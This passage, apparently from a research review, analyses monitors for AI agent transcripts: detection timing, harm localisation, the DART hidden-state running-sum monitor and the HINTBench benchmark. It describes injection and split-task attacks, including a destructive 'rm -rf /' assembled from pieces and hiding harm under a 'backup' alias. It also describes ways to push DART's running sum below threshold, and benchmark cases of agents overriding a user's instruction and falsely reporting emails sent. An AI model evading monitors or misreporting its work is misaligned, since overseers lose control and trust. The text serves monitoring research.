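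Seeing more of the transcript can also make a monitor less accurate. On the injection split, the monitor that rates intentions was barely better than guessing, because the planted instruction is in the transcript whether or not the agent obeys it. This monitor gave the top score to 63% of the harmless runs. When Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor the same history but asked it to rate only the agent's latest action, the AUROC was 0.985. On tasks split into harmless-looking requests, this change lowered the AUROC by only 0.008.

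Mixing in unrelated requests had little effect in this benchmark. Compared with the main split, AUROC changed by no more than 0.012 and recall fell by 0.01 to 0.05 with Gemma as the monitor. The drop in the 2025 study was much larger. The maximum rule may be one reason, since extra harmless messages can't lower a score set by an earlier message. Length may also hide part of the effect. The hard runs averaged 42 messages, while the harmless runs they were compared with averaged 28, so the harmful runs had more chances to get a high score.

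### The moment of harm and the moment of detection

A monitor can correctly flag a run long before the harmful action. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues define a harm window for each harmful run. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the tool call that completes the overall goal. The median window is ten messages long for split tasks and two for injections.

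The monitor that rates intentions flagged 95.6% of the split tasks, but its first flag fell inside the window in at most 16.6% of them. That share was 43.3% for the monitor that rates the latest action and 49.5% for the one that works from quotes. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the test runs. Setting the thresholds on separate harmless runs lowered the share by about 12 percentage points on average.

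Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early, partly because the monitor that rates intentions also scores the user's messages and so often flags a request just before the agent acts on it. When only its scores for the agent's messages are counted, its share of correctly placed flags rises from 16.6% to 41.0%. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message the agent hadn't yet sent. Two were on actions that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake.

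A flag raised during preparation isn't necessarily a failure, because a monitor that can block the agent can stop it before it does harm. The drawback is that the monitor might block an agent that would have refused to finish the task anyway.

The refusal split tests this with runs that are identical to harmful runs up to the point where the agent refuses, so a monitor that reads only the past can't tell the two apart before then. Pramod and colleagues set the threshold to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs. When the agent refused at the first harmful action, the monitor that rates the latest action flagged 47% of the runs, and the monitor that rates intentions flagged 95%. The intention monitor gave the refusal message an average score of 9.3 out of 10.

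Whether these are false alarms depends on the monitor's purpose. The agent did nothing harmful, so a monitor meant to stop harmful actions shouldn't have interrupted it. But the user asked for something harmful, and an operator looking for malicious users would want to know.

### Localisation when no single step is harmful

In the read-and-send run, labelling either step as "the harmful step" would be arbitrary. An alternative is to label a set of steps that are jointly sufficient for the harm, which Pramod and colleagues define formally. The whole transcript is always sufficient for a harm it contains, so a useful label should be a minimal set, meaning one that is no longer sufficient if any step is removed. Here that set is {1, 2}. A detector that returns only the send has an IoU of 0.5 and shows the reviewer where the file went but not where it came from.

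A transcript can have more than one minimal set of steps. Suppose the agent reads one confidential file at step 1, reads another at step 2, and sends both at step 3. Either read is enough to make the send harmful, so {1, 3} and {2, 3} are both minimal. A test that removes one step at a time would flag only the send, because removing either read still leaves a leak. An evaluation could compare the detector's output with the closest minimal set, but an operator cleaning up after the leak needs all three steps, since both files have leaked.

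Another option is to label the earliest point at which the combination is complete:

$$t_{\text{complete}} = \min_{I} \max(I),$$

where $I$ ranges over the jointly sufficient sets and $\max(I)$ is the last step in a set. This gives step 2 in the original run and step 3 in the longer one. Schneider provides a theoretical basis for this kind of label. He proves that a monitor that only watches a program run can enforce a policy only if every violation shows up in some finite beginning of the run, which no later step can repair. The shortest such beginning ends at the step that the monitor must block.

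This works well when the policy is an exact rule. A monitor can only assign a probability to a user's intention, so the evidence first suffices at the earliest $t$ where $P(h \mid \tau_t)$ reaches a chosen threshold. That point can come before the combination is complete, as it did for many of the early flags, and it moves if the operator changes the threshold. The set and the point provide different information, so it would make sense for a benchmark to report both.

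Pramod and colleagues' timing results exclude the 105 runs in which no action is harmful in itself, so they don't cover runs of this kind. Deciding which runs to exclude is also difficult. When a model from another company labelled 40 of the hard runs, it chose the same message as the first model in only 27, and the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all.

### The cost of a longer view

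A monitor that rereads the whole history at every step processes far more text. If each of $T$ steps has $\ell$ tokens, a monitor that reads each step once processes $\ell T$ tokens, and one that rereads everything processes

$$\ell(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{\ell T(T+1)}{2}.$$

If a monitor rereads the transcript so far at every step, it processes 510,000 tokens for 50 steps of 400 tokens, instead of 20,000. Asking it to reason at length before answering adds more computation and may not help. When Pramod and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6 27B, the model generated 38 to 113 times as much text and its AUROC fell slightly. Gemma generated 49 to 80 times as much text, and its AUROC rose by 0.013 to 0.036.

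Monitors may also become less reliable as the history grows. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of its seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop.

A longer history also contains more combinations of steps that could look incriminating by chance. A twelve-step run has 66 pairs of steps, and a fifty-step run has 1,225. If one harmless pair in a thousand looks like part of an attack, the average number of false matches per run rises from 0.07 to 1.2.

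Simple rules about combinations have the same problem. Schneider's two-state monitor would stop an agent that reads invoices and then emails a summary to a colleague, even if the user asked for this. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a narrower rule, which blocks an outgoing call only if it carries data that the agent read within the last few calls. This should cause fewer false alarms, but with the suggested limit of five calls, it would miss a file that the agent sends much later. ChainWatch is only a design so far, so its error rates haven't been measured.

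Compressing the history can reduce the processing needed. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) convert the history into a short internal representation that steers the agent's model away from unsafe actions, and they report attack success rates below 8%. Their method acts directly on the model instead of flagging steps, so it doesn't show a reviewer which steps are risky.

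Text summaries are easier for people to check. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic that summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens and then summarises the summaries, usually for one user at a time. Human raters judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. But each first-level summary covers only one interaction, so it may omit details that matter only in combination with another. If it leaves out which file the agent read, the second-level summary can't connect that file to something the agent sends later.

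A monitor has to look across interactions when no single transcript contains the whole task. In an example from Sumers and colleagues, a user asks an agent to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the site or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers with fake clicks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of decomposition attacks, clears the conversation between subtasks, so even a perfect monitor of single transcripts would get only one subtask at a time. For cases where one agent hands the pieces to several others, Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the coordinating agent, because its transcript contains all the requests.

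## DART: adding up small shifts across a transcript

A monitor that adds up evidence across a transcript needs scores that average about zero on harmless steps. Otherwise the total drifts as the transcript gets longer, as it did for transcript D. DART, a monitor that reads an agent's internal state instead of its text, had this problem on real agent runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built it to catch attacks spread over many steps and tested it on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, 2026).

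### From hidden states to a running sum

For each token it reads, a language model computes a list of numbers at each layer, called a hidden state. Each hidden state also depends on earlier tokens. DART uses the latest token's hidden state at one fixed layer as a summary of everything the agent has read so far.

It takes a new reading after each segment. A segment is a new piece of context, such as a user message or a tool result, plus whatever the agent wrote since the previous segment. In the invoice transcript, the call that opens invoice 4 and the bill that comes back form one segment. If $h_0$ is the hidden state after the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and $h_{i+1}$ is the state after segment $i$, counting from zero, then the segment changes the state by

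$$\delta_i = h_{i+1} - h_i.$$

To learn which changes go with harm, Wang and colleagues take 30 harmful and 30 harmless runs and subtract the average harmless change from the average harmful one:

$$w = \bar\delta^{+} - \bar\delta^{-}.$$

The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. A segment's score is the distance that its change moves the state along the chosen direction $u$, which is $w$ in the uncorrected version of the method. DART then adds up the scores:

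$$r_i = \delta_i \cdot u, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i \le t} r_i = (h_{t+1} - h_0) \cdot u.$$

The second equation holds because the intermediate states cancel, so the running sum is the net movement of the agent's hidden state along the direction since the run began. Each hidden state reflects the whole history, so a segment's score can depend on earlier segments, unlike the scores in the read-and-send example. For instance, a send can score differently after a confidential read. Scores can also be negative, so later segments can cancel earlier ones.

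DART raises a flag when the running sum crosses a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set so that 10% of harmless calibration runs would cross it. A transcript's score is therefore the highest value its running sum reaches. After a flag, DART finds the segment with the largest single score so far, quotes it in a reminder to the agent to refuse, and lets the run continue. The extra reading took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per segment on the test machine.

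### Two test sets with different signal density

In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built MT-AgentRisk from 365 harmful tasks for agents with tools such as a terminal, a database or a web browser. A language model rewrote each task as a series of user requests, 3.19 on average. Wang and colleagues count every turn as advancing the harm, so the signal density is $k/T = 1$.

*ASEval* (Ma, Du et al., 2026) instead starts from a harmless multi-turn conversation and inserts an attack. The attack may be in a single user message or tool result, and only 20.8% of attacks spread over several turns. In the ASEval runs used to test DART, an average of 1.8 of 6.7 segments contain injected content, a signal density of about 0.26.

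A simple model shows why this matters for a sum. As noted earlier, independent scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ give a sum with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. If a harmful segment scores $d$ higher on average than a harmless one, then

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{kd}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = \frac{k}{T}\,\sqrt{T}\,\frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

A single harmful segment, read alone, has a signal-to-noise ratio of $d/\sigma$. Summing all $T$ segments improves on this only if the number of harmful ones, $k$, exceeds $\sqrt{T}$. With 3.2 harmful turns out of 3.2, the sum multiplies the ratio by 1.8. With 1.8 out of 6.7, it multiplies the ratio by 0.7, because the noise from the harmless segments outweighs the signal from the second injection.

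High density doesn't guarantee detection, though. Wang and colleagues also ran the uncorrected monitor on conversations without tools where every turn counts as part of the attack. It caught at least 92% of successful attacks on five models but only 14% on the sixth, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### How harmless drift swamped the sum

The model above assumes that harmless scores average zero, but on ASEval they didn't. In an offline diagnostic, harmless segments moved the state along the uncorrected direction by an average of −6.0 for Qwen3-8B and −28.1 for Qwen3-32B. The direction still separated single segments fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.791, but the running sum on whole transcripts had AUROCs of 0.409 and 0.477, no better than guessing.

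A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Each harmless segment scores −6, and each injected segment scores +4. The harmful run has injections in segments 4 and 5, counting from one, and the harmless run has none.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the harmful run | −6 | −6 | −6 | +4 | +4 | −6 | −6 |
| Running sum, harmful run | −6 | −12 | −18 | −14 | −10 | −16 | −22 |
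| Running sum, harmless run | −6 | −12 | −18 | −24 | −30 | −36 | −42 |
| Running sum, harmful run, drift removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Every injected segment scores higher than every harmless one, so the segment AUROC is 1. Yet the transcript scores tie, because both running sums peak at −6 on the opening segment. The injections raise the sum, but by then it has fallen too far for them to bring it above −6.

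The same thing happened in the diagnostic. For both models, the sum peaked at the opening segment in all 40 harmful runs, although the first injection came at turn 3.75 on average. Wang and colleagues had paired each harmful run with the harmless run it came from. The two would usually open the same way, so a score taken from the opening segment could hardly distinguish them.

### Removing the drift

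The correction changes the direction, not the way DART adds up the scores. It first removes the part of $w$ that points along the average harmless change:

$$u = w - (w \cdot \hat\delta^{-})\,\hat\delta^{-}, \qquad \hat\delta^{-} = \frac{\bar\delta^{-}}{\lVert\bar\delta^{-}\rVert}.$$

The average harmless segment now scores zero, but individual harmless segments still vary around that average, and a run may contain several that shift the score in the same direction. Wang and colleagues therefore also remove from $u$, in the same way, the directions in which harmless changes vary most. For ASEval, they remove 16 directions in total, including the average, out of the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B's hidden state.

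Each part of the correction fixes a different problem. In online runs with Qwen3-8B, removing only the average cut the share of harmful runs whose score peaked at the opening segment from 17% to 5%. But the transcript AUROC rose only from 0.712 to 0.750, and the monitor flagged 20% of harmless runs. Removing one further direction raised the AUROC to 0.912 and brought false alarms back to zero. Removing all 16 directions raised the AUROC to 0.958.

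The removed directions mostly reflect ordinary tool use. For Qwen3-8B, a segment's position in the run explains 57% of the variation along the average harmless change. The next directions mainly separate tool results from user messages, and some of the later ones separate one tool from another. Segment length explains little of the variation.

Transcript scores can improve even when segment scores do not. In the constructed example, adding 6 to every score leaves the ranking of segments unchanged but raises the seventh running sum by 42. In the offline diagnostic, the corrected direction raised transcript AUROC to 0.857 for Qwen3-8B and 0.894 for Qwen3-32B. Segment AUROC fell to 0.723 and 0.766, respectively, because the correction removed directions that contained some of the evidence of harm.

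The corrected sum works much better than the simple noise model predicts. Online, Qwen3-8B's segment AUROC was 0.685. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, with ASEval's signal density, that segment AUROC would give a sum an AUROC of about 0.63. The corrected sum's measured AUROC was 0.958.

Two effects could explain the gap. First, a random fluctuation in one reading raises one change and lowers the next by the same amount, so it cancels in the sum and noise doesn't grow with transcript length. Second, an injected instruction stays in the agent's context and may keep moving the hidden state in later segments that the benchmark labels harmless. That would lower the segment AUROC while improving the transcript score.

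### Detection in the online runs

In the online tests, the monitor scored each segment during the run, without seeing later ones. The figures come from 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs per model and benchmark. They are not comparable with those from the offline diagnostic, which used an earlier version of the ASEval pairs. Each table cell shows the result before and after the correction.

| Model | ASEval AUROC | ASEval attacks caught | MT-AgentRisk false alarms |
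|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.712 → 0.958 | 33% → 78% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.644 → 0.897 | 25% → 75% | 12% → 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.603 → 0.979 | 7% → 75% | 15% → 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.573 → 0.946 | 12% → 85% | 35% → 17% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.710 → 0.943 | 40% → 60% | 28% → 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.651 → 0.942 | 10% → 78% | 30% → 17% |

The corrected monitor caught 60% to 85% of the ASEval attacks and flagged no harmless ASEval run on any model. With only 40 harmless runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%. On MT-AgentRisk, the monitor caught every attack on every model, with or without the correction. Its false-alarm rate after the correction averaged 12%, slightly above the 10% budget, and exceeded the budget on three models. If 2% of runs are attacks, catching all of them with a 12% false-alarm rate gives a precision of about 0.15.

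The perfect record on MT-AgentRisk is weaker evidence for adding up shifts than it looks. Wang and colleagues compared a reminder that names the largest contributor with one that names the two largest. The two reminders named different content in only 2 of 160 harmful runs, which they explain by saying that many flags came when there was only one segment to name. For the difference to be that small, this must have been true of nearly all the flags, so the monitor usually flagged the first turn, before there was anything to add up.

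A flag on the first turn counts as a correct detection because the benchmark treats every turn as harmful. But if the opening requests look harmless, it's unclear what the monitor detected. Some of them may already look harmful. In 69.6% of the tasks, Li and colleagues left the original harmful task intact and hid it behind an extra layer. In one example, a turn gives a destructive command the innocent alias "backup", and a later turn runs it, so the turn that defines the alias contains the whole command. The monitor could also be responding to differences in how the harmful and harmless conversations are written.

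### Alarms before the attack arrives

ASEval labels the injected segments, so it's possible to check whether a flag came before the injection. If the attacker's text arrives in segment 4 and the monitor raises its flag at segment 2, the flag still counts as a detection. But it is a false alarm, because at segment 2 the agent had read nothing from the attacker and the same opening could have led to an ordinary run.

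In the split tasks in the previous section, the user already had a harmful goal, so an early flag could be a response to real preparation. Here, a flag at segment 2 would send a reviewer to a harmless segment, and the agent would receive DART's reminder to refuse a legitimate request.

Before the correction, the monitor flagged four of the 40 harmful runs on Qwen3-32B, all before the first injection, so its 10% detection rate included no real detections. After the correction, 84% to 87% of flagged runs crossed the threshold at or after the first injected segment. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each had 31 flagged runs, of which 26 or 27 met this condition. Counting only those runs lowers each model's detection rate from 78% to about two thirds.

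The remaining four or five early flags are odd, because the monitor flagged none of the 40 harmless runs. If a harmful run matches its harmless source up to the injection, the monitor should have flagged both runs at the same early step. Chance could explain the difference if the tested harmless runs came from other pairs. Otherwise, the harmful runs must differ from their sources before the first labelled injection.

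Ma and colleagues used a stricter rule when they tested two guard models on their benchmark. The guards classified each turn, and only a flag on an injection turn counted as a detection. The guards caught between 2.7% and 17.8% of harmful runs. These results are hard to compare with DART's because the agents and the selection of runs differed, but the scoring rule is better because it doesn't count a stray early flag as a detection.

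### Which segment DART names

With the corrected direction, the highest-scoring segment was an injected one in 78% to 83% of cases for five of the six models. A segment picked at random would be an injected one 22% to 30% of the time. After the correction for chance described in the section on measurement, these rates are roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

Qwen3-8B is the exception. In its online runs, the correction raised the transcript AUROC from 0.712 to 0.958, but the named segment was right 67.5% of the time both before and after. Offline, the same model's localisation had improved from 75% to 80%. Llama-3.1-8B improved more, from 53% to 83%. The correction therefore doesn't reliably improve localisation, which makes sense because picking the largest score doesn't require the scores to add up properly. In the constructed example, the two injected segments already have the highest scores even though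 the running sum is useless.

Any segment that carries injected content counts as a correct answer here. In the invoice transcript, that would be step 5, the injection point, and naming step 6 would count as a miss. A high score doesn't show whether the tool's result or the agent's own text moved the state, because a segment also includes the agent's latest reasoning and tool call.

If the monitor catches 75% of attacks and identifies an injected segment in 80% of those, it gives a useful pointer for 60% of all attacks. MT-AgentRisk can't provide such a figure because every turn counts as harmful, so any answer would be right.

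Naming a segment in the reminder had mixed effects on the agent. On MT-AgentRisk, Wang and colleagues compared DART's reminder with a general warning that doesn't name a segment. Across four models, attacks succeeded in 43.8% of runs with DART's reminder and 50.0% with the general warning. But for Qwen3-8B, naming the segment raised the rate from 30% to 40%. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the reminder raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues think small models treat the quoted instruction as a new command and follow it.

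Across all six models, DART lowered attack success from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. ToolShield, a defence by Li and colleagues that gives the agent written safety lessons about its tools, lowered attack success to 55% on MT-AgentRisk. But an attack counted as successful here whenever the agent's final response wasn't a refusal, and DART's reminder explicitly asks for a refusal. Ma and colleagues warn that an agent can refuse in words while its tool calls carry out the attack, so they judge the actions instead.

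### Whether action rules can catch split tasks

Wang and colleagues claim that rules about single actions are never triggered by attacks like those in MT-AgentRisk, because each action is permissible on its own. Their evidence comes from AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against hand-written rules before the call runs. AgentSpec reduced successful attacks to zero on AgentDojo but blocked nothing on MT-AgentRisk, where 80% to 100% of attacks succeeded.

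The two benchmarks differ in who the attacker is, as well as in whether the harm is split. AgentSpec's rules block an action that changes something if the user's task and environment never authorised its target. That works on AgentDojo, where the attacker is an outsider and the user wants something else. In MT-AgentRisk, the user is the attacker and asks for every step, so the rules would permit many of these actions even if the user made the whole request at once. AlignmentCheck would have the same weakness, since it compares actions with the user's request. Li and colleagues found that LlamaFirewall, which includes AlignmentCheck, lowered attack success on MT-AgentRisk by only 3%.

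AgentSpec's rules are also tool-specific. A rule about sending messages in a chat program, for example, doesn't apply to a database. When Wang and colleagues took rules written for one set of tools in AgentDojo and applied them to another set, the rules caught almost nothing.

These tasks could trigger other action rules. For example, a rule against mass deletion would apply to an MT-AgentRisk attack that lists some directories and then deletes each one. Dai and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the user asks for one function that returns "rm -rf" and another that returns "/", then has the agent join the outputs and run the result, which deletes every file. The agent's last request contains only the function names, but a rule enforced where the operating system runs commands would apply to the complete command.

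Rules with memory can also catch some combinations of actions, as Schneider's two-state monitor does for a read followed by a send. Most of the harmful runs that Pramod and colleagues studied also contained an action that looked harmful by itself. AgentSpec's failure therefore shows that these particular rules don't stop a malicious user, but it doesn't establish the much broader claim about action rules in general.

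### Other pooling rules

Wang and colleagues argue that the maximum suits one sharp injection and the sum suits harm that builds up over several turns. But they don't report both rules on the same MT-AgentRisk or ASEval runs. The comparison would matter most for ASEval, where harm is sparse and the uncorrected sum failed.

A rough calculation suggests that scoring each run by its highest segment score would have been a much stronger baseline than the uncorrected sum. The calculation assumes a seven-segment run with two injections and independent, normally distributed scores that separate single segments at the offline AUROC of 0.828. Under these assumptions, the maximum would give a transcript AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.409 for the uncorrected sum and 0.857 for the corrected sum. Real scores aren't independent, so this estimate would need to be tested.

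One appendix compares scoring the change in the hidden state with scoring the state itself. On AgentDojo, with the direction fitted on three sets of tools and tested on the fourth, scoring changes gave a mean AUROC of 0.925 and scoring states gave 0.884. This supports fitting the direction to changes, but it doesn't test the sum, because a running sum of changes is the current state's position along the direction, measured from a fixed starting point.

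### Limits

DART needs the agent's hidden states. Companies that run open models and developers of closed models have access to them, but customers who use a closed model through an API usually don't. Wang and colleagues tested no models above 32 billion parameters, so it's unknown whether the method would work as well on the much larger models behind many commercial agents. Each model also needs its own direction, fitted to labelled examples of attacks.

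The direction may detect misplaced instructions more than harm. In a controlled test on Qwen3-8B, a similar direction flagged 100% of malicious instructions planted in the agent's context and 98% of harmless ones worded the same way. It never flagged long harmless text that contained no instruction. The harmless ASEval runs contain no planted instructions, so the lack of false alarms there doesn't show whether DART would wrongly flag harmless ones.

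The signal is also weak when an agent misbehaves without an injection or a split task. On a benchmark of such cases, held-out AUROC was at most 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models and near chance for the weakest.

None of the attackers in these tests tried to evade DART. Because scores can be negative, an attacker might add harmless-looking text that moves the hidden state back down before each harmful request, keeping the running sum below the threshold. With an open model, the attacker could fit a similar direction and test attacks against it.

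## HINTBench: language models that read the whole transcript

DART's signal was weak when an agent misbehaved without being attacked, and HINTBench covers only failures of that kind. Wang and colleagues at Baidu, a different team from DART's, assembled 596 transcripts in which the user's request is harmless, the tools are genuine and nobody plants an instruction. A monitor reads the finished transcript and reports whether the run was unsafe, which steps were at fault and what kind of fault each step contained.

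In one transcript, the agent finds a team meeting in the user's calendar and asks whether to cancel it. The user says yes, then notices in the same message that the meeting is with an outside partner and tells the agent not to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway. In another, the mail server times out, but the agent reports that it has emailed everyone. The benchmark is meant to exclude ordinary errors without serious consequences, though the second example is close to being one.

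The labels use five broad types of fault:

- **Goal:** the agent does something the user didn't authorise.
- **Capability:** it relies on a tool, parameter or permission it doesn't have.
- **Factual:** it states something about the world without evidence.
- **Procedural:** it skips a required check or confirmation.
- **State:** it loses track of what has succeeded or failed.

These divide into twelve subtypes. The transcripts average 24 steps, and the 430 risky ones contain 978 risky steps, or about 2.3 each.

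### Inserting the faults and checking them

Wang and colleagues started from 30 settings, such as banking and travel booking, each with its own tools and rules. For each setting, a language model outlined a safe run and expanded the outline into a transcript. To make a risky version, a model proposed places where the safe run could go wrong. The researchers' program sampled one to three of these places and rewrote the action, tool call or report at each, so the position of each fault was known from the start. The program then expanded the altered outline into a new transcript.

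Three annotators then voted to accept or reject each of 1,147 candidates. Any two of them agreed 80.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.54. Working backward, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 58% of candidates, because the annotators accepted most of them:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.808 - 0.582}{1 - 0.582} = 0.54.$$

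The benchmark's 536 synthetic transcripts come from the 685 candidates that all three annotators accepted. Dropping the 331 candidates the annotators disagreed on makes the labels more reliable but also removes borderline cases that a deployed monitor would encounter. The kappa measures agreement on whether to keep a candidate, not on which step was at fault.

A human baseline is the best check on the step labels. Three other people, who had trained alongside the annotators but couldn't see the labels, did the same tasks as the models and found most of the labelled steps.

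The remaining 60 transcripts, half of them risky, are rewritten versions of patterns from audits of office agents.

### Detection against localisation

The table gives results on the synthetic transcripts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unsafe runs and the F1 for safe runs. It is stricter than the F1 for unsafe runs alone. A program that called every run unsafe would get an F1 of 85 for unsafe runs but a macro-F1 of only 43.

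| Reader | Detection, macro-F1 | Locating steps within three messages, F1 | Same, with the right broad type | Same, with the right subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 91.0 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 45.9 | 36.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 43.6 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 56.6 | 44.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.6 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 10.7 |

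Macro-F1 over transcripts and F1 over steps aren't directly comparable, but the human scores are a useful reference. Humans score almost as well at locating faults as at detecting unsafe runs, while Sonnet 4.6 scores 21 points lower at locating faults than at detecting unsafe runs.

Part of Sonnet's drop comes from the prompts. Wang and colleagues used one prompt for detection and others for localisation, where models also had to give a verdict on the run. Sonnet's verdicts under the five-type localisation prompt had a macro-F1 of only 68.2, so its scores of 80.3 and 59.4 came from different sets of answers. Opus 4.6's detection score, by contrast, rose from 76.1 to 78.9 with the same change of prompt.

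Detection also produces many false alarms. Sonnet flagged 87.5% of the risky runs and 24% of the safe ones, under a prompt that told it to lean toward "unsafe" when in doubt. If 2% of real runs contained such a fault, Sonnet's precision would be about 0.07. The humans flagged 94.5% of the risky runs and 11% of the safe ones, which would give a precision of 0.15 at the same 2% rate.

Wang and colleagues ran each guard model with its native prompt. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B flagged 96% of the risky runs but also 93% of the safe ones, while ShieldGemma-9B, a content-moderation model, flagged only one risky run out of 400.

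Sonnet failed to locate 64% of the factual faults and 49% of the procedural ones, compared with 25% of the goal faults. One plausible reason is that an unrequested booking stands out, while an invented address looks like any other until the reader checks what the tool returned.

Naming the fault type is harder for models than for humans partly because of a labelling convention. When a step breaks several constraints, annotators use the first type that applies in this order: goal, capability, factual, procedural, state. The human evaluators had trained on this rule, but the models' prompts didn't state the full order. Sonnet labelled 17% of procedural faults as goal faults and only 12% correctly. Some of these errors may be reasonable answers that broke a rule the prompt hadn't fully stated.

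The models ranked in a different order on the 60 rewritten real cases, where GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 78.2 and Sonnet 67.2. Wang and colleagues advise against ranking models on these cases because there are only 30 runs of each kind. They report no localisation results for the rewritten cases, so all the evidence on localisation comes from synthetic data.

### What the tolerance adds

Accepting answers within three messages of the label makes random guessing score much higher. Suppose every transcript has 24 messages, half of them from the agent, and each risky transcript has two risky steps, far from each other and from either end. A program that picks two of the agent's messages at random in every transcript, safe or risky, would have an expected F1 of about 39, compared with about 14 if only exact matches counted. The true chance level is probably somewhat below 39, because risky steps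 near the end of a transcript have fewer messages within range.

On this estimate, Sonnet's 59.4 is about 20 points better than guessing. When the type must also be right, a program that also picked one of the five types at random would score only about 8, so the 45.9 is better evidence than the 59.4 that the model understood what went wrong.

Qwen3-8B scored 28.7, below the guesser's score, because it labeled most of the risky runs safe and so flagged few steps. About two thirds of the steps it did flag were within three messages of a fault.

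Wang and colleagues don't report an F1 for exact steps, so it's unclear how many of Sonnet's answers counted as correct were near misses. HINTBench's strict accuracy, described earlier, doesn't show this because it also requires every type to be right. The reported human strict accuracy is 81.29%, the same as human recall of steps with the right type. The two human figures also match to two decimal places in the results for the twelve subtypes. This looks like a copying error, so the human strict accuracy is uncertain.

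### Cutting the transcript after the first risky action

A monitor that works during a run can't read the end of the transcript. To approximate this, Wang and colleagues cut each of the 400 risky transcripts just after its first risky action and mixed them with 400 openings of safe transcripts. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1, 64.4, and Sonnet was less than 0.1 behind. Because half of these openings are safe, the fairest comparison is with a balanced sample of full transcripts, on which Sonnet scored 82.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 72.7.

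| Model | Risky runs flagged, full | Risky runs flagged, cut | Safe runs flagged, full | Safe runs flagged, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 40.3% | 24.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 45.0% | 40.4% | 13.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.0% | 39.8% | 15.4% | 6.8% |

When the transcripts were cut, the models labeled runs safe much more often, and no general model caught more than 45% of the risky runs. This is partly a change of threshold, since the models flagged fewer safe runs too, but they also became worse at distinguishing risky runs from safe ones. Sonnet's yes-or-no answers correspond to an AUROC of 0.82 on full transcripts and 0.67 on cut ones.

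Missing evidence doesn't seem to be the main explanation. When the agent cancels the meeting, the user's instruction not to do so is already in the transcript. However, a cut transcript contains only one fault, while a full one averages 2.3, so the monitor has fewer chances to detect one. If Sonnet detected each fault independently, flagging 87.5% of full transcripts would correspond to detecting about 60% of single faults, but it flagged only 40% of cut transcripts. Losing the later faults may therefore account for a little over half of the drop. The rest could come from losing a tool result or later message that reveals the error.

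A live monitor would also give many verdicts per run, so its false alarms would accumulate as they do under the any-step rule. With a 6.5% false-alarm rate per verdict, twelve independent verdicts would produce at least one false alarm in 55% of safe runs. The test measures only one verdict per opening. The section on StepShield and StepGuard discusses how to score the timing of a warning.

### Why more reasoning did not reliably help

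More reasoning had little effect on the models' localisation and sometimes made detection worse. Opus 4.6's detection score fell from 79.1 with extended reasoning off to 75.3 with the largest budget, while its localisation score rose from 56.4 to 57.3. GPT-5.5's detection score fell from 73.0 at low effort to 68.8 at high effort, while its localisation score rose by about two points. Sonnet scored best on detection at the second-largest budget. With 536 transcripts, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

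Wang and colleagues suggest that longer deliberation doesn't ensure that a model keeps track of what the user permitted, what each tool returned and which steps depend on which. They offer this as an interpretation, not a finding. The prompts may be another reason. The detection prompt already requires an analysis of each of the five constraints before the verdict, and the localisation prompts require written reasoning in the answer. The model therefore works through the transcript in writing even with extended reasoning off, so a larger reasoning budget adds less than it would if the model answered only yes or no.

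Including worked examples in the prompt also had mixed effects. With examples, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 34.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.0 for detection on a 200-transcript subset, compared with 74.2 and 68.9 on the full set without examples.

### Newer models

In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on HINTBench, but only on detection. They trained a small model to choose the relevant safety policy from a library before judging a run, and compared it with 19 other models. The table gives F1 for unsafe runs.

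| Model | HINTBench | ATBench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98.6 | 90.4 | 83.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
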